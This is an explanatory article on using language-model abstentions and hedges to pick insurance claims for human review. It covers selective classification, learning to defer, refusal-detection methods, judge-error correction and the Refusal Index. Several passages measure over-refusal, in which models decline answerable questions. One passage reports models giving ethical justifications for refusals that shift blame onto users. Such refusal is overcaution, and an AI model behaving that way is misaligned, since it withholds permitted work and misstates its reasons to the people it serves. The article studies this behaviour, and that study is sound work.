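# Model abstention and hedging as signals for human review

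## What abstention, hedging and escalation are

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces a written reply to a written request. It usually gives an answer, but sometimes it declines to answer or qualifies its answer. An organisation that runs the model over many cases can use those two kinds of reply to decide which cases a person should review. In the 1950s, engineers working on pattern recognition were already studying machines that decline doubtful cases.

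Insurance claims are a convenient example. Claims staff read the medical records, adjusters' notes and other narrative documents in each file by hand, and code what they find into categories for actuaries. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes this process as slow and inconsistent between reviewers. Language models can do part of the reading. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) used millions of past warranty claims to adapt a model that recommends a corrective action from the claim narrative, so that adjusters can decide faster.

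Suppose an insurer asks such a model, for each household claim, whether the water damage began before the policy did. The model answers yes or no on most files. On one it replies "I cannot tell from this file", which is an abstention, a reply that withholds a definite answer for any reason. On another it replies "Probably before, although the plumber's report is undated", which is a hedge, wording that lowers the stated certainty of an answer the model still gives. Escalation happens when the insurer's software puts a file in an adjuster's queue instead of acting on the model's answer. Because this step happens in the system around the model, the insurer can ignore every abstention, and it can also escalate all claims above a certain sum, whatever the model replied.

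Papers use these terms differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. The survey would class "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Calling this a hedge is more useful when designing a review queue, because the response contains an answer that the system could act on and that a reviewer could later mark right or wrong.

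### Three causes of abstention

An answer such as "I cannot tell from this file" does not show why the model abstained. Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into three groups: a fault or gap in the query, a limit of the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates the groups with pairs of questions that differ only in the part that should make the model abstain.

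Their example of a faulty query is "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" More than one film has that title, so the question has no single answer until someone adds "2006". To illustrate a limit of knowledge, they replace *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented title, *Starlight Reverie*, and ask who wrote the novel. Abstaining here is a knowledge refusal. To illustrate human values, they contrast a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. Declining the lock tutorial is a safety refusal.

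These categories can overlap. A question about who wrote a nonexistent novel arguably has a false premise, which would make it a faulty query. Wen and colleagues give a clearer example of a knowledge limit, a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a real person about whom a model may have learned little. They also classify questions that nobody could answer, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, as problems with the query rather than with the model's knowledge.

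Their survey turns the taxonomy into a decision rule. A designer scores each request x and candidate reply y from 0 to 1 on three functions: a(x), how answerable the request is; c(x, y), how confident the model is in the reply; and h, how well the request and reply accord with human values. If any score is 0, the system abstains. If all are 1, it returns the reply. Otherwise, it combines the scores using a rule the designer chooses. This workflow is idealised. An adjuster reading a chatbot's reply doesn't see separate values for a, c and h, and the three causes also partly overlap inside models.

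### Missing knowledge, incomplete inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The taxonomy has no category for unfamiliarity itself. An input can be unlike anything the model or its testers have seen and still be clear, harmless and easy to answer. But people who monitor models tend to confuse missing knowledge, incomplete inputs and out-of-distribution inputs, perhaps because any of them can lead a model to answer "I cannot tell".

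A useful test for missing knowledge is whether a fully informed expert could answer from the same input. For example, a claim file may be complete and ordinary, but the mechanic's note gives the cause of damage as a code that one small manufacturer uses. A model that never learned the code can't settle the claim, even though an adjuster who knows it could do so without more documents from the claimant.

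When the input is incomplete, even an expert can't determine the answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely. It represents a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, and the values already observed. The problem is underspecified if more than one value of the target variable is consistent with those constraints and observed values. In the paper's animal-guessing example, the clue "can swim" leaves shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. A model might know everything about all four and still have no grounds for choosing. A household claim that is missing the second page of the plumber's report is underspecified in the same way, even if the model knows the format well.

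A model can still get an incomplete case right, because the likely answer is often the correct one. Huang and colleagues report that a model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly on MediQ, a medical benchmark, using only the partial patient information it was given at the start. An insurer that used wrong answers to find incomplete files would therefore miss many of them.

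An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train a model or test a system, so the term means little unless the comparison set is named. Suppose the insurer tested its system on household claims in English and then receives a complete marine cargo claim in Portuguese. The claim is very different from the test set, but it may be ordinary compared with the model's training text, and the model may answer correctly. The insurer still has reason to be careful, because it measured its error rate on other kinds of claim.

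For older classifiers, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A classifier makes an ambiguity rejection where it cannot recover how the input relates to the right label, for instance because the data omit a relevant feature or the chosen type of model is too simple. It makes a novelty rejection when the input is too different from the training examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) places such inputs in regions with little or no training data. Broken sensors, deliberate manipulation and gradual change in the incoming data can all produce such inputs.

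The two rejections call for different measurements. Many classifiers estimate P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, but not P(x), how common such an input is. Such a classifier can assign a high probability to a label even when the input comes from a region with no training data. Low confidence is therefore at best indirect evidence that an input is novel, and a confident prediction gives little reason to think the input is familiar.

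The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A missing page requires a letter to the claimant, an unknown code requires a specialist, and the cargo claim requires a check on whether the system should handle cargo at all. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, built a comparable scheme into an assistant for merchants at the e-commerce company Shopify, in which a coordinating model passes requests to smaller specialised models. They trained the specialised models to abstain with a reason and one of four labels: ambiguous query, insufficient input, missing capability, or misrouting (the request belongs with another specialised model). The coordinator can then ask the merchant for clarification, send the request elsewhere or use another fallback. With this training, the share of requests that received a correct response rose from 68.5% to 78.9%.

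### One reply and the rate over many

A single abstention is a reason to escalate that file before anyone acts on it. The abstention rate, the share of all inputs on which the model abstains, is useful for detecting changes across many files. If the insurer's rate doubles, a scanner may have started dropping pages, the company may have begun selling a new kind of policy, or a supplier may have updated the model. An engineer then has reason to investigate, but can't tell from the rate alone which files to review.

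An abstention rate is also unreliable when it is based on few files. If a model handles a hundred files a week and abstains on each with an independent 4% chance, it will abstain on eight or more in about one week in twenty by chance alone. The rate can also hold steady while the model's behaviour changes, for example if it stops abstaining on files with missing pages and starts abstaining on sound ones.

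### Precision, recall, coverage and selective risk

Four quantities describe how well a signal picks out cases. Wen and colleagues compute the standard measures from a table that compares what the model did with what it should have done. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 claims.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model should answer | 820 | 40 | 30 |
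| Model should abstain | – | 20 | 90 |

Precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted, here 90 of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of cases deserving an abstention that got one. Counting only the bottom row as deserving cases gives 90 of 110, or 82%. Wen and colleagues also count the 40 wrong answers from the top row, reasoning that a model about to be wrong should have abstained, which gives 90 of 150, or 60%. The lower figure is the better measure for a review queue, since the insurer wants a person to catch those 40 errors too.

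The 30 abstentions in the top row are an upper limit on over-refusal (abstaining on a request that the model could and should have answered), because the model might have got some of those files wrong. The table also counts correct answers to incomplete files as errors, although the MediQ figures suggest that such answers are common. This is defensible if the insurer wants answers that the file supports, but misleading if it only wants to know how often the answers are true.

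Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, here 880 of 1,000, or 88%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, here 60 of 880, or 6.8%. Improving one measure can worsen another. For example, a model that abstained on every case would have a recall of 100%, but a precision of 11% and a coverage of zero.

Designers can choose a point on this trade-off. Xie and colleagues had four language models judge whether each of 1,202 human-labelled requests called for an abstention, and of which type. The best single judge reached 90.5% precision and 90.4% recall. Accepting a label only when all four judges agreed raised precision to 96.2% and lowered recall to 89.8%. The researchers required unanimity because they wanted clean training data, but they suggest requiring less agreement when the aim is to find cases for human review and a missed case matters more than a false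 alarm.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

C. K. Chow set out the classical form of the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A recognition system calculates the probability of each possible class given the input. If the highest probability falls below a threshold, the system rejects the input; otherwise it names the most probable class. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs, and the right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. The result assumes the system has the true probabilities. Real systems estimate them from data, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is then no longer appropriate.

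El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification for this setting. Their selective classifier is a pair: a classifier f, and a selection function g that in the simplest case equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. With ℓ as the loss from a wrong answer, the two quantities from the claims table become

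coverage: φ(f, g) = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(f, g)

where E is the average over the inputs that the system will meet. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could answer some cases and never be wrong. If one of the rules under consideration is exactly right, it can: the system keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. With finitely many candidate rules, the share of rejected inputs shrinks as training data accumulate. With infinitely many, there may be no useful guarantee at all. Even for simple linear classifiers they construct a case in which a system that must never err has to reject everything.

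Practical systems accept a tolerable error rate and aim to answer as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk below a target. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to do this with an already trained neural network. Their procedure ranks a set of labelled examples by the network's confidence and searches for a threshold. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while the network answered almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The guarantee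 assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so it would not extend to the Portuguese cargo claim.

Geifman and El-Yaniv had a numerical score for every input and could set the threshold for abstaining wherever they liked. But when a language model writes "I cannot tell", training has already set the threshold. An engineer who has only the text can shift it by rewording the instructions, without knowing in advance how far it will move.

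Selective classification also leaves out whoever receives the rejected case. *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, compares abstaining to routing a caller to a customer representative, which is often cheaper than a mistake. But the representative can be mistaken too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, made that possibility part of the training objective and called the result learning to defer. Let s equal 1 for cases that the model passes on and 0 for the rest. Learning with a reject option minimises the sum over cases of

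(1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · γ

where γ is a fixed penalty for passing. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with the loss that the human decision-maker would incur on that case:

(1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · (expert's loss)

Madras and colleagues prove that the objectives for learning to reject and learning to defer are equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise they can lead to opposite actions. Suppose that a model for detecting melanoma is unreliable on the non-pigmented form of the disease, and the doctor is even less reliable. A model with a reject option sends those patients to the doctor because its confidence is low, while a model that has learned to defer classifies them itself because the doctor is more likely to be wrong.

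Learning to defer needs information about the expert as well as the model. Madras and colleagues found real decision data hard to obtain and ran their experiments on partly simulated decision-makers. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a training method that requires only samples of the expert's decisions. An insurer may have such samples in its archive of settled claims, but it would also need to know which of those decisions were correct to learn where its adjusters go wrong.

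## Counting abstentions and hedges in model output

Before the insurer can calculate an abstention rate, a person or a program has to decide whether each reply is an abstention. The method used can change the count considerably. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, lists three common methods: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", running a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge each reply. Engineers who can see a model's internal scores can also use them to check how the reply is about to begin.

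### Phrase lists and opening words

Searching for a fixed list of phrases takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it misses refusals in unexpected wording. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 strings, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", on 200 replies from 32 models. Human annotators counted 94 refusals, and the list missed 41 of them, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. Its flags were right 93.0% of the time, which implies 53 real refusals and 4 false alarms, so a count based on the list would have been 57 instead of 94.

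A list of common abstention phrases would miss "the plumber's report gives no date", though an insurer could add its own phrases. The list would also flag "I'm sorry to hear about the flood. The damage began before the policy" because it contains "I'm sorry", even though it is a plain answer. If a supplier's update changes how the model phrases its refusals, the count can fall while the model declines just as often.

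The second method uses the way a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, collected 17 tokens that tend to open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "Cannot". They then calculated a margin for each input x, before the model had written anything:

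Δ(x) = highest logit among all other tokens − highest logit among the 17 abstention tokens

A negative margin means the model favours opening with an abstention. Across ten models and three question sets, the sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time on average. Most mismatches were replies that opened like an answer but turned into an abstention partway through.

That agreement probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Nguyen and colleagues labelled the full replies by pattern matching, and both methods could miss a refusal in indirect language. One of the 17 tokens is "I", which opens "I don't know" but can also open "I think the damage began in March". Still, unlike a phrase list, the margin gives engineers a threshold they can adjust.

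### Models as judges

A judge model can recognise a refusal that uses none of the expected words. Many studies of abstention now use the judge instructions from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The judge reads a question and a reply, then outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the reply abstains. Itai and colleagues use the same instructions with a different judge, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reprints much of the wording, and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) adapts the instructions.

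The instructions define abstention broadly. It includes asking for clarification of an underspecified question, and acknowledging that a question is ambiguous and then answering every reading. An approximate answer counts if it comes with a disclaimer that the model's knowledge may be out of date. The reply "Leopards don't have wings" also counts when the question is whether winged leopards fly faster than birds. A direct answer doesn't count as abstention only if it comes "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty".

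This breadth suits a benchmark that tests whether a model detects a problem, but it makes the count hard to use for a review queue. The judge might count "Probably before, although the plumber's report is undated" as an abstention, even though the insurer could act on the answer. It would also count "Which of the two leaks do you mean?", which the claimant may be able to answer without an adjuster. An insurer that borrows the instructions should therefore add a separate question about whether the reply contains an answer.

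The judge's instructions also include a label showing whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. New claims have no such label, so accuracy measured with it may not hold for them.

To test possible judges, Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, using half to refine the judge and half to measure it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 88% accuracy, with 86% precision and 83% recall. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, reached 89% accuracy, with 96% precision and 77% recall. Despite its slightly higher accuracy, GPT-4o would give a worse count of abstentions. The number of flags per true abstention is recall divided by precision, so on that sample Llama's count would be about 3% too low and GPT-4o's about 20% too low.

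Other judges tend to flag too many replies. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks with software tools, the judge disagreed with a human majority on four of 200 replies, and all four were false alarms. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of judges flagged 25 of 50 replies as refusals, and human annotators agreed with 20. The panel missed no refusals, and the three annotators were split on all five disputed replies.

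High agreement with human labels doesn't show that the definition of abstention is useful. The judge in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* matched human labels on 96.33% of 300 replies, but the annotators had followed guidelines consistent with the judge's instructions, so they too would have counted a clarifying question as an abstention.

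Published rates also use different denominators. Itai and colleagues define the abstention rate as recall, the share of queries requiring abstention on which the model abstains. They use "OAR" for over-abstention, the share of answerable queries on which the model abstains. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* uses "OAR" for the overall abstention rate, and a higher figure is better on incomplete questions.

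### Scoring hedges

Hedges vary in strength, and readers disagree about how strong a given hedge is. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each expression with a distribution of perceived confidence instead of a single number.

They began with expressions ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". For each one, a language model wrote 20 sentences by working the expression into statements such as "The neighbour is home", which a reader has no way to check. Three other models scored every sentence three times, from 0 to 100, for how confident it sounded. That gave up to 180 scores per expression. The researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over that range with two parameters, α and β:

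mean perceived confidence: μ = α / (α + β)

concentration, or strength of agreement: κ = α + β

Suppose, using invented values, that "probably" had α = 14 and β = 6, while "I would think" had α = 1.4 and β = 0.6. Both have a mean of 0.7, so a rule that uses only the mean would treat them alike, even though about one reading in six would put "probably" below 0.6, compared with one in three for "I would think".

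A reply can contain several cues that modify one another, so Yeh and colleagues also score whole statements. Their models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. Both the ratings and the reference examples in the scoring prompt came from earlier work by Tao and colleagues, so the correlation may be lower for other expressions.

Under the scoring prompt, an unhedged answer and a firm statement that the information is insufficient both score near 100. A high score therefore doesn't show that the reply contains an answer, or that an answer is likely to be right. Estimating how likely an answer is to be right requires comparing scores with actual error rates.

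### Recording the reason and the answer separately

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, use a more detailed scheme. They gave three models that read both images and text 900 questions that the accompanying image could not answer. A judge model assigned each reply one of four labels:

- Attempted answer: the reply gives an answer, including a hedged one.
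- Evidence-based refusal: it withholds an answer because the image is insufficient, the question is ambiguous or a premise lacks support.
- Safety-based refusal: it withholds an answer because it describes the request as harmful or disallowed.
- Generic refusal: it withholds an answer without clearly giving either reason.

A separate flag marks mixed replies, which contain both refusal language and a substantive attempt to answer. The table gives the rates as percentages of all replies. The last two rows show one of the models after post-training, first with ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected replies, and then with supervised fine-tuning, which learns from example replies. In the last row, the model was also instructed to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence.

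| Model | Attempted answer | Evidence-based refusal | Safety-based refusal | Generic refusal | Mixed flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 86.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.4 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| InternVL3-2B, ORPO | 16.1 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| InternVL3-2B, fine-tuned and instructed | 0.3 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.8 |

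Around a third of the original models' refusals were generic, so a queue that sorts cases by stated reason could not place them. The last row looks almost perfect except for the final column. Of the 900 replies, 277 were flagged as mixed but only 3 had the attempted-answer label, so at least 274 of the "refusals" also tried to answer. The labels alone, without the separate flag, would not show this. The written definition of an attempted answer includes replies that contain refusal language, which suggests that the judge did not apply it consistently.

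The wording and position of instructions also affected refusals. The instruction to refuse for lack of evidence raised total refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving it from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen. An instruction about unsafe requests, irrelevant to these questions, lowered Qwen's total by only 1.6 points when placed before the question, but 21.8% of its replies changed label. Altering the models' internal activations along a direction derived from earlier answers and refusals raised total refusals by 1 to 15 points.

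None of the post-trained models refused a request to describe an image, although that is an easy test of over-refusal.

A model's stated reason for refusing is worth recording, but it is part of the model's output and may not be the cause of the refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the reasons given in 3,200 query–response pairs and finds that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, shifting the blame onto the user.

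### Correcting the rate for judge error

Even a good judge can mismeasure a low abstention rate. Suppose the insurer's model abstains on 4% of 10,000 files, and the judge catches 90% of the abstentions but wrongly flags 3% of the answers as abstentions. The judge would count 360 real abstentions and 288 false ones, for a measured rate of about 6.5%.

| | Number of replies | Flagged by the judge |
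|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 400 | 360 |
| Answers | 9,600 | 288 |
| Total | 10,000 | 648 |

The measured rate is 6.5% rather than 4%, and 288 of the 648 flags, or 44%, are false alarms. Most replies are answers, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces nearly as many flags as the abstentions do.

The insurer can recover the true rate if it knows the judge's error rates. Let θ be the true abstention rate and p the measured one. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of abstentions it flags, and q₀ its specificity, the share of answers it correctly leaves alone. The flags come from both groups, so

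p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and therefore

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, θ = (0.0648 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0348 / 0.87 = 0.04. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval.

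The insurer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from replies that people have labelled, and small samples can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If 3 of 100 labelled answers were wrongly flagged, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 8%. For the same measured rate, a false-alarm rate of 1% would imply that the model abstains on 6.2% of files, while 8% would give an impossible negative rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate rested on three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below the false-alarm rate. Its judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%.

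Correction is also difficult when the judge misses most cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) calculates that if a judge with a sensitivity of about 20% flags 10% of items, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. If the judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the rate.

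The method also requires the labelled replies to resemble the ones the insurer is counting, according to *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026). In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's error rate was 2.3% on one catalogue and 21.8% on another.

A random sample of 100 files would contain only about four abstentions, too few to estimate sensitivity. The insurer could instead check separate random samples of flagged and unflagged replies. In the example, 55.6% of flagged replies and 0.43% of unflagged ones are abstentions. Weighting these rates by each group's share of all replies gives 0.0648 × 0.556 + 0.9352 × 0.0043, which is again 4%.

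Either method corrects the rate but doesn't change the individual flags. The adjusters' queue would still include the 288 false alarms and omit the 40 missed abstentions.

### What to record for each reply

A single "abstained" column loses most of these distinctions. Four fields preserve them: whether the reply declines to answer, the stated reason, the strength of any hedge, and whether the reply includes an answer anyway. The hedge scores in the examples below are illustrative.

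| Reply | Declines? | Stated reason | Hedge (mean perceived confidence) | Answer given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot tell. The second page is missing." | Yes | Missing evidence | None | No |
| "Probably before, although the plumber's report is undated." | No | None | 0.7 | Yes |
| "I can't determine this, but I suppose it began before the policy." | Yes | None | 0.4 | Yes |
| "Which of the two leaks do you mean?" | Yes | Ambiguous question | None | No |

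The first and last replies are abstentions. The third is mixed, and the insurer can treat it as a weak answer and record the refusal wording. It should also store the full reply and the version of the judge and its instructions. If it later decides to count clarifying questions separately, it can recount the old replies instead of comparing two rates that measure different things.

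## Checking whether refusals track what the model does not know

An accurate abstention rate doesn't show whether the model abstains on the right cases. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 factual questions. Each refuses 200, and each would get 300 wrong if it had to answer all 1,000. Model A would have got 160 of its refused questions wrong. Model B would have got only 60 wrong, the number expected if it refused questions at random, since 30% of 200 is 60.

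| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have been wrong | 160 | 60 |
| Refused, would have been right | 40 | 140 |
| Answered wrongly | 140 | 240 |
| Answered correctly | 660 | 560 |
| Precision of refusals | 80% | 30% |
| Recall of errors | 53% | 20% |
| Selective risk | 17.5% | 30% |

Both models abstain on 20% of questions, which gives them a coverage of 80%. Model A's refusals cut the error rate among its answers from 30% to 17.5%. Model B's refusals leave it at 30%, so sending those refusals to reviewers would catch no more errors than sending 200 questions picked at random.

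The first two rows of the table are difficult to fill in because a refusal doesn't reveal what the model would have answered. The sample also has to be fairly large. With 100 questions, 20 refusals and 30 potential errors, refusals unrelated to errors would still catch three to nine of the potential errors in about 19 out of 20 samples.

### The Refusal Index

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a measure called the Refusal Index. A language model can reply differently each time it gets the same question, so each question i has a refusal probability rᵢ and an error probability wᵢ, the chance that the model's answer would be wrong. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two:

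Refusal Index = correlation of rank(rᵢ) with rank(wᵢ)

The index compares two rankings of the questions, one by how likely the model is to refuse them and one by how likely it is to get them wrong. It is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to refuse the questions it is most likely to get right. Because only the ranking counts, a model that seldom refuses can score as well as one that refuses often.

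Pan and colleagues use a two-pass test because measuring rᵢ directly would mean asking every question many times. In the first pass, the model may answer each question or return "UNANSWERED". In the second, it gets only the questions it refused and is told it must always answer. The researchers then know whether the model refused each question and whether its answer was wrong, which gives four counts like those in the table above.

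To turn the counts into a correlation, they assume that every question has two hidden scores, Z_R for the tendency to refuse and Z_W for the tendency to err. The scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when Z_R is above a threshold τ_R, and its answer is wrong when Z_W is above a threshold τ_W. The refusal rate r and the overall error rate μ fix the thresholds:

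τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. That leaves only ρ to estimate. Pan and colleagues choose the value that makes the four counts most likely. With the thresholds fixed, this is the value at which the predicted share of questions both refused and wrong equals the observed share:

P(Z_R > τ_R and Z_W > τ_W) = observed share refused and wrong

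A standard formula then converts ρ into a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

For both models in the example, r = 0.2 and μ = 0.3, so the thresholds are about 0.84 and 0.52. Model B's observed share is 0.06, exactly 0.2 × 0.3, so ρ and the index are both 0. Model A's share is 0.16, which requires a ρ of about 0.80 and gives an index of about 0.79.

The index's advantage over precision and recall is that it does not change when only the refusal rate does. Suppose a more cautious instruction makes Model A refuse 400 questions instead of 200, with ρ unchanged. The same formulas predict that about 247 of the 400 would have been errors. Precision falls from 80% to 62%, recall rises from 53% to 82%, and selective risk drops to about 9%. The index stays at 0.79 because the model is no better or worse at telling hard questions from easy ones.

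An insurer could use the index to compare models that refuse at different rates. To plan its review queue, it would still need precision, recall and selective risk at the refusal rate it intends to use.

### What Pan and colleagues found

They tested 16 models on five datasets. The main one was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that are hard even for strong models. Another, PreciseWikiQA, has questions generated from Wikipedia. The other three come from FaithEval, which pairs each question with a passage that is misleading, self-contradictory or missing the answer.

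Pan and colleagues changed how often models refused SimpleQA questions by using four versions of the first-pass prompt. The versions differed in how strongly they instructed the model to be cautious and in how many of their ten worked examples ended in a refusal, from none to six. For five models, the researchers measured variation across the four prompts as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The refusal rate varied by 0.39 on average. The F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with accuracy on attempted questions, varied by 0.22. The Refusal Index varied by only 0.09, although it varied by 0.23 for one model, Gemma-3-12B.

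The prompts therefore mostly changed how many questions the models refused, and had much less effect on how well refusals matched errors. If an insurer tells its model to be more careful and the abstention rate doubles, the instruction has probably raised the confidence level below which the model refuses. The insurer has little reason to think that the refusals now match the model's errors better.

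Pan and colleagues also compared the Refusal Index with a method that needs more computation. They asked each question 100 times, used the share of non-refusals as a confidence score, and calculated how well that score separated right answers from wrong ones. The results correlated with the index at 0.85. This supports the method better than their test of the normal distribution against three alternatives, because a four-cell table with fixed totals has only one free number and so gives little information about the shape of the hidden scores' distribution.

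Model family predicted the index better than size or accuracy did. Accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about 24% of the variation in the index between models. The two Claude models scored highest, and they and most of the Qwen models did better than their accuracy would predict. The Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that each developer's training data and methods are responsible. The study tested only a few models from each family, all from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products. The weak link with accuracy is more useful to a buyer, because a model can answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still be worse at refusing the ones it would get wrong.

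Rankings by the index were only moderately consistent across eight test settings. Their agreement was 0.47, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random ones score 0.25. Rankings by F-score agreed much more, at 0.90, but largely because they reflected accuracy and refusal rates. Once the researchers removed those influences, the F-score's agreement fell to 0.39, while the index's was 0.49. An insurer should therefore run the two-pass test on its own claims instead of relying on a ranking from trivia questions.

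The check should also attach the documents the model will see in use. The index averaged 0.48 across five models on PreciseWikiQA. It fell to 0.24 when half the questions came with contradictory passages, and to 0.32 when half came with passages that lacked the answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when every document supplied by a search system was irrelevant, models often refused questions they could have answered from memory.

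The two-pass test works only if the model follows the instruction to answer in the second pass. Pan and colleagues count a reply that still declines as wrong, so if a model keeps declining, its refusals can seem to track what it does not know better than they do. They say that most models rarely did this. The index also needs more questions than an accuracy score does to give a stable result, and it may not apply to safety refusals, since a model that declines the lock-picking tutorial may know how to pick the lock.

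### AA-Omniscience and current models

Most published comparisons have no second pass. One of the most recent is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall from an independent testing company. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tools. It is told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

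With c, p, i and a as the numbers of replies in those four groups, the main measures are

accuracy: A = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate: H = i / (p + i + a)

net score: N = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A hallucination here is an incorrect answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all replies that were not fully correct, including refusals, so it differs from the share of all answers that are incorrect.

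The share of questions that a model leaves unanswered can be calculated from any two of these measures. The share answered wrongly is W = A − N/100, which also equals H · (1 − A). The share not attempted or only partially answered is 1 − A − W. Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting has the best accuracy in version 1.1, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 10% unanswered or partly answered.

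Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Combining the two expressions for W gives A = (N/100 + H) / (1 + H), or about 59%. The table shows the rounded results per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |

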